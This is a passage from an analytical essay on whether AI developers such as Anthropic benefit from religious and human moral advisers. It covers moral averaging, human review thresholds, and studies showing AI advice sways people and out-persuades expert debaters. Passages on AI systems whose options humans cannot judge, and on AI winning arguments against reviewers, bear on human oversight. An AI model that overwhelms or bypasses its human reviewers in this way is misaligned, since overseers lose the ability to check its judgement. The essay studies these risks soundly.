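Independence is hard to keep, however, when the company chooses its critics, pays for dinner and asks them to sign nondisclosure agreements. Navon still sent Anthropic a 35-page critique of the constitution, asking whose values Claude is supposed to have. He also says he told the staff that if they thought Claude might be conscious, they were "nice slave owners". *NYT: Anthropic Nearly Walked Out on Pope Leo XIV's AI Encyclical* (Hale, 2026) gives a less flattering account, citing the Times's reporting that Olah proposed withdrawing from the Vatican event days beforehand because he objected to what the pope had written about AI consciousness. Olah attended in the end and thanked the pope for taking up the subject.

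### Religion as a set of principles

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to treating religion as a rule book. He told The Korea Times that this view fits religions based on scripture, especially Judaism, Christianity and Islam. A developer who looks for moral principles will therefore favour those traditions and distort others, in which ritual or relationships may matter more than principles. The religious studies scholar Tomoko Masuzawa adds that people who practised what we call Hinduism and Buddhism did not see them as distinct traditions until European scholars arrived. A developer who invites one representative of each "religion" is therefore already assuming a particular way of dividing people up.

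Keane's objection is strongest against Shields's project, which aims at an agreed list of norms. It is weaker against Anthropic, which says it is asking how character forms. As Green understands it, the company has given up on writing a rule for every case, and Navon also argues that morality can't be reduced to rules. But Anthropic still receives what the traditions know as talk and text, so a monk can explain how years of silence changed him, but his explanation can't give Claude that experience.

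Kelly Chapman, who grew up in a strict Christian sect, makes a related criticism. In *Manufacturing Virtue* (2026), she says her church taught her how to act like a good Christian, with long skirts and the right words, but not necessarily how to be one. She thinks Anthropic is making the same mistake by using faith as a technology for producing good behaviour. For her, Christian virtue depends on a love that nobody can detect from behaviour or guarantee by training. This is a version of the distinction between moral performance and moral competence, with a much higher standard for competence. She may well be right that no developer can meet it. A company can accept that and still want to know what a priest would say to a widow, because good advice helps her whatever produced it.

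A reader commenting on the Association for Psychological Science's notice of The New York Times' *Anthropic Wants Claude to Be Moral. Is Religion Really the Answer?* recommended consulting experts in cross-cultural moral psychology instead. The reader thought one or two advisers from a single background were bound to be inadequate. Researchers in this field have identified a limited number of principles that people around the world seem to share. Anthropic has since talked to many more groups and says it plans to include psychologists. The cross-cultural research would help show which values are local, but it would help less with the diagnosis, where people who share the same principles can still rank them differently.

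### The weighted average

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". This is attractive because no company or country would be imposing its own values. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, warns in The Indian Express of "tech colonialism", in which American models carry American values around the world, and a true average of humanity's views would at least avoid that.

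But someone has to choose the weights. Suppose one tradition scores 8 and another scores 3 on a scale from 0 (keep the secret from the father) to 10 (tell him). The average falls on the side of telling him only if the first tradition gets more than 40 per cent of the weight. Weighting by number of believers and weighting each tradition equally could produce opposite advice, and averaging provides no way to choose between those methods. The average can also be badly wrong, since in 1700 it would probably have fallen on the side of accepting slavery.

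Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's independent Oversight Board, worries about how mixing traditions affects them. He says a living tradition can gradually absorb ideas from others, whereas AI tends to throw everything together and so "makes sense of none of it". In an invented example of how this can happen, three traditions answer three questions about the father, and all agree that his family must tell him only if he has a right that requires it.

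| | Does he have a right to know? | Would such a right require telling him now? | Must the family tell him now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tradition B | Yes | No | No |
| Tradition C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view contradicts itself even though each tradition is consistent. A system that combined moral views one question at a time could give the relatives reasons for telling the father and then advise them not to tell him.

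Altman's remark was casual, and it doesn't show that OpenAI computes any such average. According to Cosmos Institute, the company shapes its models with a written specification and a set of adjustable personalities. Anthropic, by contrast, says it wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor". A chatbot can do that by explaining several views and leaving the choice to the user. But if the exhausted relatives want a yes or a no, it has to weigh the views in a way they won't see.

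### Whether the consultations were serious

All four participants who spoke to The Washington Post thought Anthropic was sincere. The obvious suspicion is ethics-washing, or using the moral seriousness of religion to improve a company's image, and some of the Christians who came in March wondered at first whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. Green points out that religious thinkers would soon have spotted a pretence. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, compared the company's culture to that of a good college campus and found the exchange more rigorous than her conversations with other technology companies.

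These people saw how the staff behaved, so their testimony about that is valuable. It is weaker evidence of what the company did afterwards, which most of them couldn't see. Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, suggests in Scientific American that it may make more sense to ask whether companies act ethically, whatever their intentions, and to keep their business incentives in mind. By that standard, the reminder tool counts in Anthropic's favour because the company tried an idea it had heard and reported the result, though too briefly for anyone to check it.

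Other critics think that even sincere consultation addresses the wrong question. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such consultation is at best a distraction. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute said that people should first ask whether to build these systems at all. An adviser invited to discuss Claude's character can raise that question but may struggle to get it onto the agenda.

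Cosmos Institute complains instead that Anthropic asked religious traditions, which have long experience of shaping people, mainly how to shape Claude, and said little about how Claude shapes its users. The essay's author asked Jack Clark, another co-founder, whether Claude leaves people better able to think once they stop using it. Clark said the company hadn't measured this. He imagined Claude sometimes sending users back to their diaries, friends or families.

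## Whether a highly capable system still gains from human advisers

Suppose the hospital asks the chaplain, the nurse and three colleagues to meet as a panel whenever a family wants to keep a diagnosis secret. Then it acquires an AI system that can predict what the panel would say. The meetings now seem pointless, because the system can take the predicted advice into account while the panel does other work. This objection is harder to answer than the claim that AI systems give better advice than people, because those who raise it agree that the panel's advice is worth having and deny only that anyone needs to ask for it.

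### Predicting a panel instead of convening it

One reply is that someone has to find out whether the predictions are accurate, and the most direct way is to convene real panels and compare. The hospital wouldn't need many comparisons. If the predictions matched the panel in all of 300 randomly chosen cases, the true error rate would probably be below 1 per cent, because a system with a 1 per cent error rate would match the panel in all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time. But this would be evidence only about cases like those 300. It would be of little use in judging predictions about a company's offer to imitate a dead wife's voice, which no panel has considered. A system that could tell which cases the staff would check might also do better on those than on the rest.

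The checks would also have to continue, because people's views change. A perfect predictor of American doctors' opinions in 1961 would have advised against telling patients they had cancer, and by 1979 that advice would have been out of date. If its predictions had replaced the doctors' own discussions, doctors might have taken longer to change their minds.

Another reply is that advisers change their minds when they talk to each other. The system might correctly predict that three members of the panel will start out in favour of telling the father and two against. Then the nurse mentions that he asked how long people usually stay on the ward, and all five agree that somebody should ask him what he wants to know. A defender of the objection will say that the system could predict the discussion too. That is harder, because a system that predicts each remark with 95 per cent accuracy has only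 about a 60 per cent chance of getting ten in a row right, if its errors are independent. It might still predict the conclusion, because many remarks don't affect it. But it can't predict the nurse's contribution without knowing what she knows, so this reply mostly depends on the information test.

The remaining reply is that a forecast of a response isn't the response. A bank can't treat you as having signed a loan agreement just because it correctly predicts that you would. But on most versions of response-dependence, moral judgement depends on how suitably placed people would respond, and an accurate forecast is enough to establish that. The reply works better where someone's actual agreement matters. If the father would want his sister to have a say, forecasting what she would have said doesn't give her one.

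The objection seems right about many individual cases. If a system has accurately predicted a hospital panel's advice for years, the hospital has little reason to convene the panel for every familiar family quarrel. Some advice also remains useful long after the meeting, such as the idea behind Anthropic's reminder tool. People would still have to sit on panels occasionally to check the system, and more often when something new came up.

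### Options that advisers cannot understand

A very capable system might also consider options that no panel could judge. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores this by imagining that ants had got humans to serve ants' interests, as the ants understand them. In one version, humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they can do nothing when an infection kills the ants. In another, humans breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies for the satisfaction of killing them. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but nobody could explain it to them.

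One version resembles an extreme form of the prediction objection. A council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do. The council stopped asking the ants about such things long ago. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand it would be a very different creature.

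Options that a panel can't understand are a problem for human advisers and for the objection to them. Convening the panel won't help, and nobody can check a prediction of its informed answer, because the real panel can't give one. The panel could refuse to approve anything it doesn't understand. That would protect people from the equivalent of anteater farms, but it would also rule out some good options. In another of Conitzer's stories, humans may act only in ways that ants recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal, and many colonies die.

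Unlike ants, people can ask questions and spend years learning the answers. Conitzer considers whether, with enough help, we could understand everything important that a superintelligent system does, but he sees little reason to be confident that we could. He notes that even quantum physics still defies our intuitions after a century. He also describes a system that far surpasses us intellectually but has no access to what it is like to be human, much like Mary before she saw red. Humans might still have something to tell such a system, if they could find a way to convey it.

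Conitzer thinks a lot depends on whether moral realism is true. If there are moral facts, a superintelligent system is more likely than we are to discover them, so we might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. But he asks whether we would accept letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards if that turned out to be the right thing to do. A human panel would presumably object, and a realist would have to consider that the panel might be wrong, though its members could reasonably care about more than being right.

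None of this affects the advice families need today. The relatives understand what it would mean to tell the father, say nothing, or ask him how much he wants to know. A human adviser can judge those options too, but it is unclear whether her judgement would improve on the system's.

### How accurate a second opinion has to be

Arithmetic helps show whether the system gains from a human adviser, at least for questions with agreed answers. One example is whether a patient already suspects his diagnosis, since he can later say whether he did. Suppose an AI system answers such yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time and a human 75 per cent of the time. The table shows the results on 100 questions in two cases, one where their errors are independent and one where the human tends to miss what the system misses.

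| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 67.5 | 71 |
| Only the AI system right | 22.5 | 19 |
| Only the human right | 7.5 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 2.5 | 6 |
| Disagreements | 30 | 23 |

With independent errors, they disagree on 30 questions, and the system is right on 22.5 of those, or 75 per cent. Reviewing the disagreements therefore improves on following the system every time only if the reviewer settles more than 75 per cent of them correctly. A reviewer who settles 85 per cent correctly raises the hospital's overall accuracy to 93 per cent (67.5 + 0.85 × 30), while one who settles 60 per cent correctly lowers it to 85.5 per cent. Even a perfect reviewer would reach only 97.5 per cent, because nobody reviews the questions on which both gave the same wrong answer.

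This standard is hard to meet. A second human who was as accurate as the first and made errors independent of everyone else's would settle exactly 75 per cent of the disagreements correctly, so the hospital would gain nothing by asking her. A useful reviewer needs an advantage the first human lacked, such as more time or the chance to speak to the patient.

The column for shared errors is probably more realistic for a system trained on human writing. The human is still right 75 per cent of the time, but on only four of the ten questions that the system gets wrong. They disagree on fewer questions, 23 in all, and the system is right on 19 of them. The reviewer now has to settle about 83 per cent of the disagreements correctly before she helps at all, and the best possible accuracy falls to 94 per cent. The reviewer who settled 85 per cent correctly would now raise accuracy from 90 per cent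 to only about 90.6. If the hospital could choose, it might do better with a slightly less accurate adviser who makes different mistakes from the system.

A better system makes the human's task harder still. Suppose the system is right 99 per cent of the time, the human is still right 75 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 questions they disagree on 255, and the human is right on only seven or eight of those. The reviewer would have to settle more than about 97 per cent of the disagreements correctly to improve on the system. Reviewing them could still be worth the effort if one of the system's mistakes would ruin someone's life, but a tired reviewer could easily do more harm than good.

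There is no agreed answer to whether the relatives should tell the father, so nobody can say that the chatbot is right about such questions 90 per cent of the time, or whether a reviewer has passed the threshold. Two thoughtful advisers may disagree without either having made a mistake. Their disagreement may show that the family has a real choice, and an adviser who settles the disagreement is making that choice for them.

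Comparing answers can still help. The chatbot may have overlooked the father's question to the nurse, or the chaplain may be assuming that he is like her last patient. Many moral disagreements include factual questions, such as whether he already suspects or would want his children to know, and the arithmetic applies to those. For the other questions, the relatives can ask whether the comparison revealed a consideration that they now accept as important. This test is reasonable, but a persuasive adviser could convince them that a bad consideration is important.

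### Experiments on humans and AI working together

Researchers have often tested whether people and AI systems do better together on tasks that can be scored. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each difference in performance with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores and corrects for small samples. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. Positive numbers in the table mean the combination did better.

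| Human and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The better alone, decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better alone, creation tasks | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| The better alone, where the AI was better | −0.54 |
| The better alone, where the human was better | +0.46 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment, people were right 55 per cent of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, an AI system 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI system 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the system. Telling people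 how confident the system was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

These results come mostly from older kinds of AI, but results for newer kinds look similar. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) analysed 420 papers, available by late October 2026, on generative AI, which produces text or images. Humans and AI together again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

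How far this applies to the chaplain depends on what she does. About 85 per cent of the results in the 2024 review came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of answers. "Should we tell him?" is a decision of that kind, but writing good advice is closer to a creation task, where the average effect was positive but uncertain. The experiments also needed a way to score the results, and there is no agreed way to score advice about the father.

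The roles also differed. In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI system advised and the human made the final decision. The losses may therefore show that people are bad at judging when to follow a better adviser. When a human advises an AI system, the system has to judge when to follow her, and it could be better or worse at that than people. The relatives, who have to weigh the chaplain's advice against the chatbot's, are more like the people judging hotel reviews. If the chatbot is the better adviser, they may follow the chaplain in the wrong cases.

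Average accuracy can also hide rare but terrible errors. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it may be worth including people who prevent such errors, even if they slightly lower average accuracy. A chaplain who occasionally gives worse advice than the chatbot might still be worth including if she stops one family from making a cruel mistake. Nobody has shown that human advisers do this reliably, but it is a better argument for including them than the hope that two advisers are better than one.

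### Whether advisers stay independent

This arithmetic assumes the human forms her own view. If the chaplain reads the chatbot's advice first, she may adopt its mistakes without noticing.

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways, and ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against. They then showed Americans one of these answers before asking them to judge the lever or footbridge case. The advice shifted judgements in both cases and reversed the majority view in the footbridge case. It made little difference whether participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT or from a human moral adviser.

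Afterwards, 80 per cent said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Some must have been wrong, because the judgements they said they would have made still depended on which advice they had read. So asking the chaplain whether the chatbot influenced her is a poor way to find out. The analysis covered only the 767 people, out of 1,851, who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice, so the results describe how attentive readers responded to a very early chatbot.

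Later studies suggest that the arguments may not be what persuades people. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that the advice also had an effect when it came with no argument. This fits the finding by Landes and colleagues that good reasons added nothing. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, describes two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's. The advice did not affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, whether or not they trusted AI. A chaplain who fears being wrong might therefore be the least independent adviser, even if she says she doesn't trust AI.

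*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared pressure from an AI system with pressure from other people. Its 165 participants in Russia answered 18 moral dilemmas. Some joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answers, most of which contradicted common moral views. Others heard a robotic voice that they took for an AI system. The voice gave either an answer alone or an answer with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. A control group answered without any influence.

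The AI voice that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and its answers without reasons influenced them less. Participants answered aloud and filled in a private form. In the group with the actors, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with 2.6 per cent in the group that heard the AI voice give reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that people had pretended to agree with the majority, whereas the AI system's reasons had changed their minds.

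That may be right, but the evidence is thin. The study had only about 40 people in each group, so it could have missed a difference between the effects of the AI voice and the majority. The paper's description of its conformity score is also confusing, because it takes the reference answers from the uninfluenced control group yet counts closeness to them as conformity. The gap between spoken and private answers is easier to interpret, and it suggests a similar problem for human panels. If the chaplain's colleagues speak in turn, the last to speak may only seem to agree.

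Real disagreements usually happen in conversation, which current models are very good at. In experiments from October 2025 to May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) had people discuss British policy issues by text with a human or AI system trying to persuade them. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and researched them in advance. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had outperformed them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

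The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI systems write at human speed and length. Normally the systems' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and they made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, and people were poor at telling when a partner's claims were false. So if the chaplain and the chatbot argue until one gives way, the chatbot may win because it writes more. In the earlier example, if the system won every argument, the pair would be right 90 per cent of the time, the same as the system alone.

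The participants in these experiments were talking to strangers about public policy, and their views mostly drifted back. Among those who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a family that has to decide tonight could act before the effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that the AI systems' advantage may not extend to competition with someone people already know and trust, and the relatives may trust the chaplain in this way.

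People don't always want an adviser who agrees with them, which could help preserve disagreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and then compared three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for the children. For someone who put family first, one adviser recommended keeping the time to be with them. Another recommended the same because it left her free for a bigger job later. The third recommended the promotion because the money would help her care for her family.

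Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision (40 per cent of choices). The adviser that matched both got 31 per cent, and the one that matched only the decision got 29 per cent. The researchers inferred from the questionnaire which decision each person would favour, so some of the "opposite" advice may have matched the decision the person actually favoured. The preference also faded when participants chose advisers for new tasks. They turned down all three advisers 12 per cent of the time when choosing one to consult, but 38 per cent when choosing one to act for them.

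The study measured which adviser people chose, not whether the adviser changed their minds. Still, it suggests that an AI adviser could serve as a critic, starting from the chaplain's own values and arguing for a different conclusion. She might welcome this, but she would need to have reached her own conclusion first.

### Taking the human view first

The simplest arrangement is to show the chaplain the chatbot's advice and ask whether she agrees. This is quick, and she may catch an obvious blunder. But Krügel et al. and Venerina et al. both presented the advice first and found that it influenced people. If the chaplain agrees, the hospital can't tell whether she would have reached the same view without seeing the advice.

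Alternatively, she could write down her view and her reasons before she sees the chatbot's. Then the hospital knows where they disagreed at first, and if she changes her mind, someone can ask why. She could still be persuaded, as Hackenburg's participants were after giving their opinions beforehand. Writing her view down might even make her defend a poor first answer out of pride. It also takes more of her time, because she has to think through the easy cases as well as the hard ones. None of these experiments compared the two orders. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning advisers to one or the other and counting how many planted mistakes in the AI system's advice each group caught.

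A third person could also review the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the system. She should see both sets of reasons at similar length, so that she isn't swayed by the chatbot writing more. She could ask the chaplain and the chatbot the same follow-up questions, but she shouldn't let them debate each other, so that their answers stay independent for as long as possible. This approach works only if the reviewer is good enough to exceed the threshold, and a small hospital may have no such person available.

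Dividing the work might avoid some of the difficulty. The chaplain could visit the father and ask how much he wants to know, while the chatbot lists what the family should consider. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that gave people and AI systems separate parts of a task had better results, compared both with humans alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because those studies may have differed in other ways. This division suits the diagnosis case, where the chaplain's best contribution may be a fact she gets from the father. She should still visit him before she reads the chatbot's list, because afterwards she may notice only what is on it.

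The order also matters for testing predictions. Before the panel meets, the system could record what it expects each member to say, and the staff could keep the forecast sealed until the members had written their own answers. After the panel discussed the case, the staff could compare the result with a second forecast of where the discussion would end. If the forecasts kept matching on ordinary family disputes, the panel could meet less often about those. If they were wrong whenever a family had recently arrived from abroad, for example, the hospital would know that those cases still needed a meeting.
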